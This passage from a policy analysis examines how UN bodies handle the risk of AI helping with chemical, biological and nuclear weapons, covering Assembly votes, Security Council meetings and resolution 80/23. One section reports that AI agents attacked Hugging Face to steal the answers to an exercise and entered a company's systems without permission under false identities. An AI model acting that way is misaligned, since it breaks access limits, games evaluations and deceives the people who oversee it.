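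South Korea would be a plausible candidate. It already leads the resolution on military AI, hosted the Seoul summit and has raised the subject at the OPCW. But its delegate introduced the 2025 resolution in the First Committee as a text on military AI and did not propose widening it. A wider resolution might also lose votes, because some of the 167 states that supported it may accept talks about armies but not about their own access to civilian technology.

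### Two-thirds of the speeches in 2026

AI was much more prominent at the next session, which opened in September 2026. In the general debate, where presidents, prime ministers and other delegates address the whole Assembly, 128 of 194 delegations raised it, up from five in 2022. In closing remarks reported in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said more delegations had spoken about AI than about climate change or human rights.

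The increase is so large that it must reflect a real change in what leaders care about. But a president who spent one sentence on AI counts as much as one who proposed a treaty. The count also combines leaders who fear AI with those who want more of it. Rahman's summary covered public services, scientific discovery, development and the danger of a new divide between countries. The reported parts did not mention chemical or biological weapons. The Center on International Cooperation quoted a UN summary that named control, accountability and fair access as the main issues.

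The 128 delegations therefore should not be counted as 128 likely votes for a framework on AI and weapons. Two months later, a vote on civilian AI showed how little the speakers agreed on.

### The vote that split the Assembly's members on civilian AI

In November 2026 Russia asked the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development and addressing support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The committee approved it by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). In 2024 the Assembly had adopted both of its resolutions on civilian AI without a vote.

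Most of the reported objections were to the draft's content or the process behind it, rather than to the UN discussing AI. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft, although it had joined Finland in calling for control of frontier models. The United States said the text favored particular technologies and approaches.

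Some governments outside the West had reservations too. Mexico voted in favor but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia, which helped lead the talks on the Global Digital Compact in 2024, abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

Russia presented the result as a victory over Western resistance. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the supporters were countries that wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain states and corporations, according to the Russian state broadcaster's site Vesti. Russia asks the UN to affirm the UN's role in civilian AI but opposes the resolutions on military AI. The draft was about development and access, although Russia's idea of the UN's role could in principle cover a terrorist's misuse of a civilian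 model.

China Radio International reported on 4 December that the Assembly had again adopted China's resolution on cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology in the context of international security. China's foreign ministry said after the vote that building technological barriers went against what people want. Supporters of chip and software controls would answer that some barriers keep dangerous technology from people who would misuse it.

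### Where misuse of a civilian model falls

Suppose a group with no ties to any government uses a commercial chatbot to plan a chemical attack. The resolutions on military AI do not really apply, because no military is involved. The resolutions on civilian AI cover the chatbot but treat it mainly as a means of development. The resolutions on the BWC and the CWC cover the weapon, but they concern treaties that bind states. The resolution on WMD and terrorists covers the group and its aim, but it was designed for materials and equipment that governments know how to control.

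The Assembly's division of work makes the problem worse. Disarmament diplomats in the First Committee handle military AI and WMD, while Russia took its draft on civilian AI to economic diplomats in the Second Committee. A small mission may assign the two committees to different people, who report to different ministries. Neither diplomat has to raise the chatbot case, and each could reasonably expect the other to do so.

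States have rarely defended this gap directly. Their reasons for keeping resolutions narrow come mostly from the debate on military AI. They argue that existing bodies can do the work, that definitions are unclear, that new rules might restrict access to technology, or that talks might grow into global governance. The first reason is strongest for chemical and biological weapons, because the treaties banning them already apply, but neither treaty gives anyone the right to examine a company's model.

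The argument about definitions is weaker. Ministers in Seoul described the danger in one sentence, and a government could propose in the First Committee that the resolution on terrorists include it. But to pass without a vote again, the resolution would need the agreement of China, which did not sign the Seoul statement, and of the United States, which has since turned against UN texts on AI.

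## What the Security Council can do about AI and mass-casualty weapons

The Security Council could bind the United States, China and every other UN member with a single resolution, whereas the General Assembly can only make recommendations. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. Since 2023 the Council has held at least five formal meetings on AI or on new technology. Speakers raised biological weapons at the first, but the Council has not yet used its binding powers on AI.

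### Threats to the peace, binding measures and the veto

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace. If it finds one, Chapter VII allows it to impose sanctions, authorize force or place duties on every state. The Charter does not define a threat, so the finding is largely a political judgment. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, which shows that a threat doesn't have to involve an army or even an enemy.

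The Council has treated the spread of WMD as a threat since the early 1990s, so it could fairly easily find that terrorists' use of AI to obtain them is a threat too. Finding that frontier AI is a threat whoever uses it would go much further, because it could expose ordinary commercial products to binding orders. The governments whose companies sell those products could veto such a finding.

The veto constrains the Security Council here more than any legal limit does. The UN Charter generally protects states' domestic affairs, but this protection does not apply to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A permanent member that considers AI a national matter therefore has a weak legal argument against such measures, but it can still veto them.

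Russia used its veto in 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2024 to end the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programs. Permanent members can also block investigations under the BWC's complaint procedure. In 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate its claims about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favor, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. A complaint that a major power was using AI in a secret biological weapons program would probably fail too.

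Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as holding a meeting or inviting someone to speak. The presidency also changes every month, so a member that wants the Council to discuss AI can usually arrange it when it holds the presidency.

### The meetings from 2023 to 2025

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing by the independent group Security Council Report. At the first meeting, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that a system that helps people understand biology might also help them build a biological weapon. James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, warned that AI could help governments and non-state actors seek weapons of mass destruction.

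The American meeting gave less attention to chemical and biological misuse. Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned of dangers including surveillance by repressive governments and more destructive cyberattacks, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. In the British government statement *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance.

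Between those two meetings, in October 2024, the Council adopted a presidential statement that Switzerland had written. Such a statement needs the agreement of all 15 members but creates no legal duty. The Council promised to consider scientific advances more systematically, especially when they affect peace and security. The promise is broad enough to cover AI-assisted weapons.

South Korea held an open Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, in which governments outside the Council could also speak. Guterres said AI "must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Yoshua Bengio listed easier development of chemical and biological weapons among three risks he thought should concern the Council. He also called for technical ways to verify agreements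 on AI, because countries that do not trust each other will want proof.

Governments raised drones, cyberattacks, unequal access to technology and other topics more than mass-casualty weapons, according to United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a summary of the debate. A Yemeni vice president feared what terrorists might do with AI, but cited Houthi attacks on ships as the example. Pakistan's defense minister complained that in the recent conflict with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast missiles against another. The missiles could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, which makes an attack harder to interpret in the few minutes available.

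Among the permanent members, China asked for a consensus on global governance. Britain promised "resilience" and pointed to its AI Security Institute and its support for the International AI Safety Report (UK government, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, 2025). The American delegate said that fixating on "so-called 'existential risks'" endangered progress. Nine months earlier, under a different president, the United States had praised and led UN work on AI.

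Slovenia tried to maintain attention on the subject as its term on the Council ended. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the joint statement on AI and international security that Slovenia issued with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025. Four of the Council's 15 members supported the statement, and it did not commit the others.

### The September 2026 meeting on frontier AI

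France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting for the 23rd, when ministers were in New York for the General Assembly. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation noted that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Barrot explained the decision a month later in an essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). The main reason was the accidents of that summer, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models trying to steal the answers to an exercise. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it would be naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident.

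None of those accidents involved a chemical or biological weapon, but France also argued that AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Council is responsible for responding to threats to the peace, and it already treats the spread of weapons of mass destruction as such a threat. It therefore has grounds to discuss a commercial product if that product spreads the knowledge needed to make these weapons.

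This argument is legally sound and avoids treating AI itself as a weapon. Its factual basis is less certain, because trials of how much AI helps beginners have given mixed results. The Council can act without proof, but a reluctant member could cite that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control as the main threats, and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for governments to license frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio told ambassadors the race between the companies was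 "not a law of nature" and the companies could slow down.

Amodei spoke most directly about biological weapons. According to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that bioterrorism and loss of control were serious enough to concern the Council, not only economic and technology ministries. His proposals began with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and extended to common tests and incident notices.

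Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and secure channels for sharing news of threats. He did not want "labs in San Francisco alone" to make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

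Delangue's evidence was less favorable to tighter controls. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American models. Delangue concluded that the world needs more open-source AI and should not leave powerful systems to a few companies and countries. His argument is fair for cybersecurity, where defenders often need the same tools as attackers, but it applies less well to biology, because defenders cannot fix human immune systems as quickly as they can fix software.

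All four briefers studied or built AI, and none came from the OPCW, UNODA or the BWC's support unit. Council members therefore heard claims about biological weapons without a weapons expert to say which mattered most.

### How the permanent members answered

Barrot wanted governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. He said the development of new capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand and control the risks.

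Britain went further than it had the year before. Xinhua reported in Chinese that Foreign Secretary Miliband said governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent, and that countries would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity, cooperation and equal attention to development and security. China also supported shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

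The United States accepted discussion but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador repeated the country's usual position that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments. That would leave little room for the company executives who had just spoken.

These answers were about who should govern AI in general. In the accounts by Xinhua and the Center on International Cooperation, none of the other four permanent members responded to France's point about biological and chemical expertise. They could have disagreed about global governance and still supported a text about terrorists, but nobody seems to have proposed one.

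The meeting appears to have produced no resolution or presidential statement, which is normal for a briefing. Barrot called it the first step in an international regulatory effort that would take time but was "irreversible". The most visible follow-up was the Paris Call, which France launched outside the UN on 9 November. Barrot's optimism seems premature while two permanent members reject international control.

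### The open debate in November 2026

Latvia held the Security Council presidency for the first time in November 2026. Its priorities included new technologies and Ukraine, according to the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026). The open debate on 24 November was about how efforts to resolve conflicts can keep up with technology, so it covered drones, disinformation and peacekeeping as well as AI.

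Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that Guterres told the Council it had a "special duty" to keep competition over new technology from destabilizing international security. He mentioned AI's risks in the life sciences and in nuclear command, but autonomous weapons were more prominent. A week earlier in Geneva, about 100 countries had tried and failed to start negotiating a binding instrument on those weapons.

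France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, reminded members of the September meeting. Kilani (2026) reports in *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle* that the main threats he listed were cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and competition for scarce natural resources. He also warned about the use of AI to design ballistic missiles in the Middle East. In Kilani's account, he did not repeat France's argument about biological and chemical expertise, but he wanted to keep terrorists from exploiting new technologies and asked the Council's sanctions committees to take those technologies into account.

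A new informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November. It cannot make decisions for the Council, but it could give diplomats a regular place to hear from specialists before a crisis. Its value for WMD risk will depend on whether members invite specialists in pathogens and toxins as well as specialists in drones.

### What a binding resolution could require

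The obvious precedent is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII. It requires every state to control materials related to weapons of mass destruction and to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire these weapons.

A new resolution could say that those duties apply when someone uses AI. That would be useful as a signal but would change little in law, since states must already outlaw a terrorist's attempt to make a nerve agent, with or without a chatbot. The more serious gap concerns developers, who have no intention of helping anyone make a weapon. The Council could require states to make frontier developers on their territory:

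- test new models for chemical and biological uplift before release
- protect model weights from theft
- report serious attempts at weapons misuse to a national authority

The national authorities could then report to a Council committee, much as governments already report on how they carry out Resolution 1540. The Council could also require cloud laboratories to check their customers, which would help even if a customer had used a downloaded model that no developer can monitor.

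Every state would have these duties, but the rules on developers would matter most in the few countries where frontier companies operate. Those governments would still write their own laws, which would probably differ. Companies have not agreed on when a model's help becomes dangerous, and the Council's diplomats are less qualified than the companies to decide. A resolution might therefore require states to set a threshold without specifying it.

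Some governments complained in 2004 that the Security Council's 15 members were making law for everyone else. They could object to Council rules on AI with at least as much reason. But a treaty on developers' duties could take many years, and states could stay out of it. Guterres's proposed framework could be ready sooner but would not be binding.

Like a bilateral deal against terrorists, a resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 would not cover government weapons programs, because the permanent members are unlikely to order inspections that might include their own laboratories.

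### Five gaps and the case for adapting what exists

In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation proposed a more modest approach in *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, which identifies five practical gaps in how the Council deals with AI. The first two columns below list the gaps and the matching proposals. The third applies them to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which the Center's summary does not discuss separately.

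| Gap | Proposed adaptation | Possible use against AI-assisted WMD |
|---|---|---|
| No structured access to technical expertise on AI risks | Recurring briefings on AI | Model testers and weapons experts could brief members together |
| Uneven attention to AI in work on particular countries | Regular analysis of AI risks in country files | Reports on North Korea could cover AI in its weapons research |
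| Difficulty in deciding who is responsible for AI-enabled harm | Greater use of expert bodies to monitor violations | Investigators could ask how a group obtained technical help |
| Little clarity about AI and Article 39 | An explanation of when AI contributes to a threat to the peace | Members could agree that terrorists' use of AI to seek WMD qualifies |
| Slow use of AI in the Council's own work | More AI tools for prevention, peace operations and sanctions monitoring | Analysts could look for suspicious trade in controlled materials |

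The Center argues that a dedicated committee or a new agenda item would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists. It therefore wants the Council to use its existing tools more fully. Events since then support this view, because the informal expert group met in November even though the permanent members were as divided as before.

Security Council Report also described disagreement over whether the Council should discuss AI at all. Some members think the Council must follow technology closely to prevent threats, while others would leave most of the discussion to the General Assembly and specialist forums. Russia worried that the Council might pre-empt the results of other UN talks on digital security and autonomous weapons. That objection is weaker for chemical and biological misuse by terrorists, since neither of those talks deals with it.

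Recurring briefings would be the easiest change. Russia may dislike hearing from companies and the United States may suspect that the briefings would lead to governance, but neither can veto an invitation to speak. The harder problem is that executives would decide how much to reveal about their own models, and nobody on the Council could check their claims. A weapons expert from the OPCW or a national laboratory could at least ask better questions, preferably in a closed meeting.

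Expert bodies are much more vulnerable to being blocked by a single member. The panel on North Korea would have been the natural place to study whether a sanctioned government was using AI in its weapons programs, but Russia's veto ended it before the Center made its proposal. France's idea of bringing new technology into the sanctions committees' work faces a similar problem, because the committees normally decide by consensus and one member can block a finding that embarrasses an ally.

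The Article 39 proposal is harder to judge. The United States would almost certainly reject any wording that treated frontier models as a threat or gave the Council a role in overseeing developers. Russia would probably reject it too, since it wants states to choose their own controls. China generally supports a larger UN role but would want assurance that a security finding could not become a new reason to deny other countries technology.

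The Council is more likely to adopt a finding limited to terrorists. All five permanent members voted for Resolution 1540, and none of them wants a terrorist group to have a biological weapon. The United States could accept the finding without accepting any international control over its companies, and Russia could accept it because states would still pass their own laws. But the narrow scope that might get it adopted also means it would do little about developers.

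The Center expects the least resistance to its last proposal, the use of AI in peacekeeping and conflict prevention. That seems right, and the Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of this kind on 2 September 2026. Better early warning of wars would be valuable, but it would do very little to stop someone using a chatbot to plan a chemical attack. The Council risks treating progress on the easiest part as progress on the whole subject.

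The Center also sees value in the debates themselves. When states repeat a principle often enough and act on it because they believe the law requires them to, it can become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Human control over weapons might eventually become a rule this way. Custom would help less with chemical and biological misuse, which is already banned, because the missing rules concern testing and access to models. The United States has objected to international control of AI at both recent September meetings, and a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming can usually avoid being bound by it.

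According to the Center, the Council mostly has the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to change how it uses them. For AI-assisted WMD, some of the necessary mechanisms are also missing. The Council's expert advisers on Resolution 1540 focus on national laws and controls over materials, and no Council body has the means to test an AI model or the right to see a company's records.

An attack could change the permanent members' positions quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council ordered every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism. If terrorists used AI to carry out a biological attack, members might have to write rules for developers just as fast. They would write better rules if they had already spent time with people who understand both the models and the weapons.

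## Human control over nuclear launch as a test of agreement

Many governments already agree that a human being, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents have jointly endorsed this principle. Some people see it as a model for bringing AI and weapons diplomacy together because rivals accepted it without a treaty, inspections or a new organization.

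They have found it much harder to agree on what the principle requires. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on human control of nuclear weapons, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

A launch order comes at the end of a long process. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also includes the systems that tell leaders an attack may be under way, help them choose a response and carry their orders. AI could enter at several points:

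- **Warning:** Satellites look for the heat of missile engines, and radars track objects in flight. Software could help distinguish a missile from a fire, reflected sunlight or a civilian rocket.
- **Data fusion:** A program could combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture, and filter what officers see.
- **Decision support:** Software could estimate the damage from an attack, list possible responses and predict how the enemy would react to each.
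- **Communications:** Software could route messages around damaged links and look for intruders or forged orders.

All of these uses could make nuclear weapons safer. Better warning systems would raise fewer false alarms, and more reliable communications would make leaders less afraid of losing contact with their forces. But Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, warned that AI could introduce weak points into command and control. Armed forces adopt AI to reduce uncertainty, but unreliable data and brittle algorithms can create a new kind of uncertainty.

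Garcia also warned that AI could weaken countries' confidence that they could strike back after an attack. If one country's software became good at finding another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second country might feel pressure to launch early in a crisis. That could happen even if neither country used AI in its own NC3.

A promise about the final decision does not cover any of these earlier steps. The Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, describes how human approval can become "rubber-stamping". Its examples are Lavender and Gospel, AI targeting tools reportedly used in Gaza. They count as decision support because a person must approve each target, but outsiders know little about how often that person rejects a recommendation. Ploughshares worries that similar tools could be used in early warning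 and nuclear command.

### A hypothetical false alarm

Suppose a country has warning satellites and radars, with a separate team interpreting the data from each. About 100 times a year something ambiguous happens, such as a research rocket taking an unusual path. Each team mistakes one such event in 1,000 for an attack. If their mistakes are independent, both teams will mistake the same event for an attack one event in a million, or about once in 10,000 years.

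The country then installs an AI program that cleans the data from both systems before either team sees it. The program also misreads one ambiguous event in 1,000. But when it does, both teams see the same false missiles and confirm each other's mistake, so a double false alarm now happens about once every ten years.

One night the program mistakes a research rocket for an attack. The duty officer tells the president that satellites and radar both show an attack, and that the first missiles will land in eight minutes. Another program estimates that the country would lose most of its land-based missiles if it waited. The president asks whether the warning could be wrong, hears that both systems agree, and orders a launch.

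A human made that decision, so the country kept its promise. The president could not have known that the two confirmations came from one mistake. The figures are invented and real systems have more checks, but the example shows why it matters whether human control covers the warning as well as the order.

People have caught false alarms of nuclear attack before. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov could see that the number of missiles made no sense, but a program that merged several sources into a single confident assessment might have hidden that detail from him.

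In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement about AI-assisted warning would help the president in the example more than another statement about who gives the order.

### What governments have promised

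The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and analysis that come before a decision. However, each government decides for itself which actions are critical, and "involvement" could mean little more than a person monitoring a screen.

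In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to make the same pledge, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was remarkable because the two governments had agreed on little else about AI. But their understanding covers only the decision, so the United States has made a narrower promise with China than with its allies. The president in the example would have satisfied the understanding with China, but under the three-power promise there would at least be a question about who had checked the warning program.

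The United States continued to support the principle after its change of president. In October 2025, the Trump administration joined Britain and France in repeating the three-power promise, and in November 2026, Trump and Xi reached their own understanding in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions.

A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took the principle to a wider group. According to SIPRI, governments had mostly focused on autonomous weapons when discussing military AI, but have paid more attention to its other uses since 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a document that repeated the three-power wording. In the same paragraph, they stressed the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of WMD, including to terrorists. The document is one of the few to address both human control of nuclear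 weapons and the misuse of AI by terrorists, but it isn't binding and China did not endorse it.

Support had fallen by the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Only 35 of the 80 states signed its recommendations, as Ermert (2026) reported in *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War*.

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico began consultations on a General Assembly resolution in July 2025. It submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, later co-sponsored it, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. None of the sponsors has nuclear weapons, but other governments tested theirs in what are now Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

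The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) as resolution 80/23. It demanded that states keep human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Those states would voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out the policies, as far as national security allows. The Assembly called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026.

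The resolution is broader than the Biden-Xi understanding quoted in its preamble because it covers whole systems as well as the decision to launch. The preamble also describes how a false warning could mislead a leader. AI could leave less time to respond, produce false information or be hacked, and people might trust its answers too readily.

The Assembly did not define "human control and oversight". Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons or make clear how the follow-up should work. The Swiss delegate also thought one paragraph confused general digital risks with AI risks and might overstate the chance of an AI error directly causing a nuclear incident, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

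### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, as Klare reported. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore.

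| State | Vote | Reason given in the committee |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
| United Kingdom | Against | Same joint statement |
| France | Against | Same joint statement |
| Russia | Against | Premature, with no agreed definitions |
| Israel | Against | None on 30 October or 3 November |
| North Korea | Against | None on 30 October or 3 November |
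| China | Abstained | None on 30 October or 3 November |
| India | Abstained | Complex subject, and AI could improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | None on 30 October or 3 November |

The Assembly's broader resolution on military AI won 167 votes that month, 49 more than this one. The vote count is a poor measure of how many governments accept the basic principle. The United States, Britain, France, China and India have all said publicly that humans should decide on nuclear use, but none of them voted for this resolution.

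France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three Western nuclear powers, repeated their promise of human control immediately after its complaint about how the resolution treats AI's benefits. The complaint has some basis, because the resolution mentions AI's possible benefits for verifying nuclear disarmament but not for making warnings more accurate or communications more reliable.

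But Australia made a similar complaint and voted yes. Its delegate wanted more balance but thought the resolution usefully signalled that other countries expect human control and openness about nuclear policy, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Japan also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, but it abstained. Like Australia, it relies on American nuclear protection.

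The missing benefits therefore probably do not fully explain the three opposing votes. The resolution asks nuclear powers to publish doctrine and explain to others how they apply it, neither of which their own promise includes. It also repeatedly ties human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons. Governments that intend to keep their weapons for a long time may prefer to make the same promise in their own words.

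Russia rejected both the text and the forum. Its delegate said that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. The false alarm shows that the lack of a shared definition is a serious problem, since two reasonable people could disagree about whether the president was in control. But governments can only settle the definition by discussing it. Russia wanted those discussions to take place mainly among the nine states with nuclear weapons, as part of wider talks on strategic stability, but no regular forum is limited to those states.

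India's explanation for abstaining was more encouraging. India thought the subject needed more discussion and did not want to stigmatize a whole technology, but it also stated that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. A resolution can therefore lead a government to put its position on record even if that government does not support the resolution.

Countries without nuclear weapons were not entirely satisfied either. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition to seek agreement, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back". Yet the changes may have won some votes, because Switzerland cited the more balanced text as a reason for its support. Iran and Zimbabwe voted yes but insisted that reducing nuclear risks must not replace disarmament.

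RSIS considers the resolution a key platform for continuing dialogue. That is generous, since Mexico had assured delegates that the text created no new process or mechanism and cost nothing. ORF, an Indian think tank, more cautiously calls it a move toward risk reduction, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments, in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*. Under the agenda item, any member could propose a successor resolution in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether any did.

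### The 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

The NPT review conference in spring 2026 offered a better chance of agreement, because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to the treaty. Proposals for human control over NC3 at first had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). InDepthNews (2026) reported that Russia alone opposed the AI wording in earlier drafts and that the final draft left it out.

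If Russia was the only objector, the other four nuclear powers in the treaty were apparently willing to accept some language on AI. Three of them had voted against resolution 80/23 a few months earlier, and China had abstained. This suggests that they object more to particular texts than to the principle, and might accept a text negotiated in a forum they trust.

Even after the AI wording was dropped, the four-week conference ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and American diplomats insisted on keeping it, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran also objected that the final draft no longer condemned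 American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

Even if Russia had accepted the AI wording, the dispute over Iran would probably have blocked the document. The BWC has the same weakness, because it also works by consensus and a dispute over one issue can block agreement on others.

Other meetings in 2026 showed that many people wanted human control but did not bring the nuclear powers closer to agreeing on it. Klare reported that many participants at the UN's June exchange in Geneva on military AI said humans must make decisions on nuclear use, although most of the discussion concerned conventional warfare. The United States did not attend.

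At a meeting on 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans the weapons, called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Another 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty also took part, as did 46 observers, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states, the only governments that could carry out the demand, boycotted the meeting.

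### Why chemical and biological misuse is different

Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and each controls its own and can decide who may order their use. No AI company can launch a nuclear missile, and a terrorist using a chatbot cannot give a valid launch order. All nine governments could therefore promise to keep launch decisions under human control without asking a company to change a product.

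Chemical and biological misuse could involve anyone with access to a capable model, which may be an ordinary commercial product. To solve this problem, governments would have to regulate AI companies, laboratories and suppliers as well as make promises about their own conduct.

The principle of human control also offers little help against terrorists who use AI models. A terrorist who asks a model how to make a toxin, judges the answers and chooses the target is in full control, and the danger comes from what the terrorist wants to do and how much the model helps.

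Human control is also an easy promise for leaders to make. Few presidents would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so the promise protects their own authority. Rules on biological misuse, by contrast, could delay a profitable model or make it less useful to scientists. Governments' support for human control is therefore weak evidence that they would accept these rules.

The closest equivalent for biology would be a promise by governments not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Like the nuclear promise, it would be short and concern governments' own conduct. James Lewis considered such a promise by the American, Chinese and Russian presidents, and Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for a ban. But the BWC already forbids governments from developing biological weapons, so a new promise would mostly repeat an existing duty. It would also do little about terrorists.

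Outsiders cannot easily check a government's claim that officers really question an AI warning, or a company's claim that its safeguards work. In both cases, a rule about the last step comes too late if earlier steps have gone wrong. Reserving the launch order for a human leaves open how an air force should test its warning software, and banning the finished weapon leaves open when a developer should test a model.

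### Whether the nuclear principle helps or distracts

The best reason to keep working on the principle of human control over nuclear launch is that doing so gets rivals to talk about AI and weapons at all. American and Chinese leaders discussed human control again under a new American president, and their governments have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Officials who know whom to call about a faulty warning system may find it easier to report that a model helped someone design a pathogen.

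Negotiators can also learn from the nuclear talks which words cause disagreement. They have already seen that human control over the "decision" to use a weapon covers much less than control over the actions "informing" that decision, and that a government can endorse human control while rejecting a request to explain how it works. People negotiating rules for model testing will have similar arguments over what counts as a dangerous capability and how much a company must disclose.

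But these habits will not automatically spread to biology. The people who know nuclear warning systems work in defense ministries and military commands, while the evidence on biological misuse comes largely from AI companies and government institutes. If only military officials run a channel, they might never hear about a suspicious customer of a commercial model.

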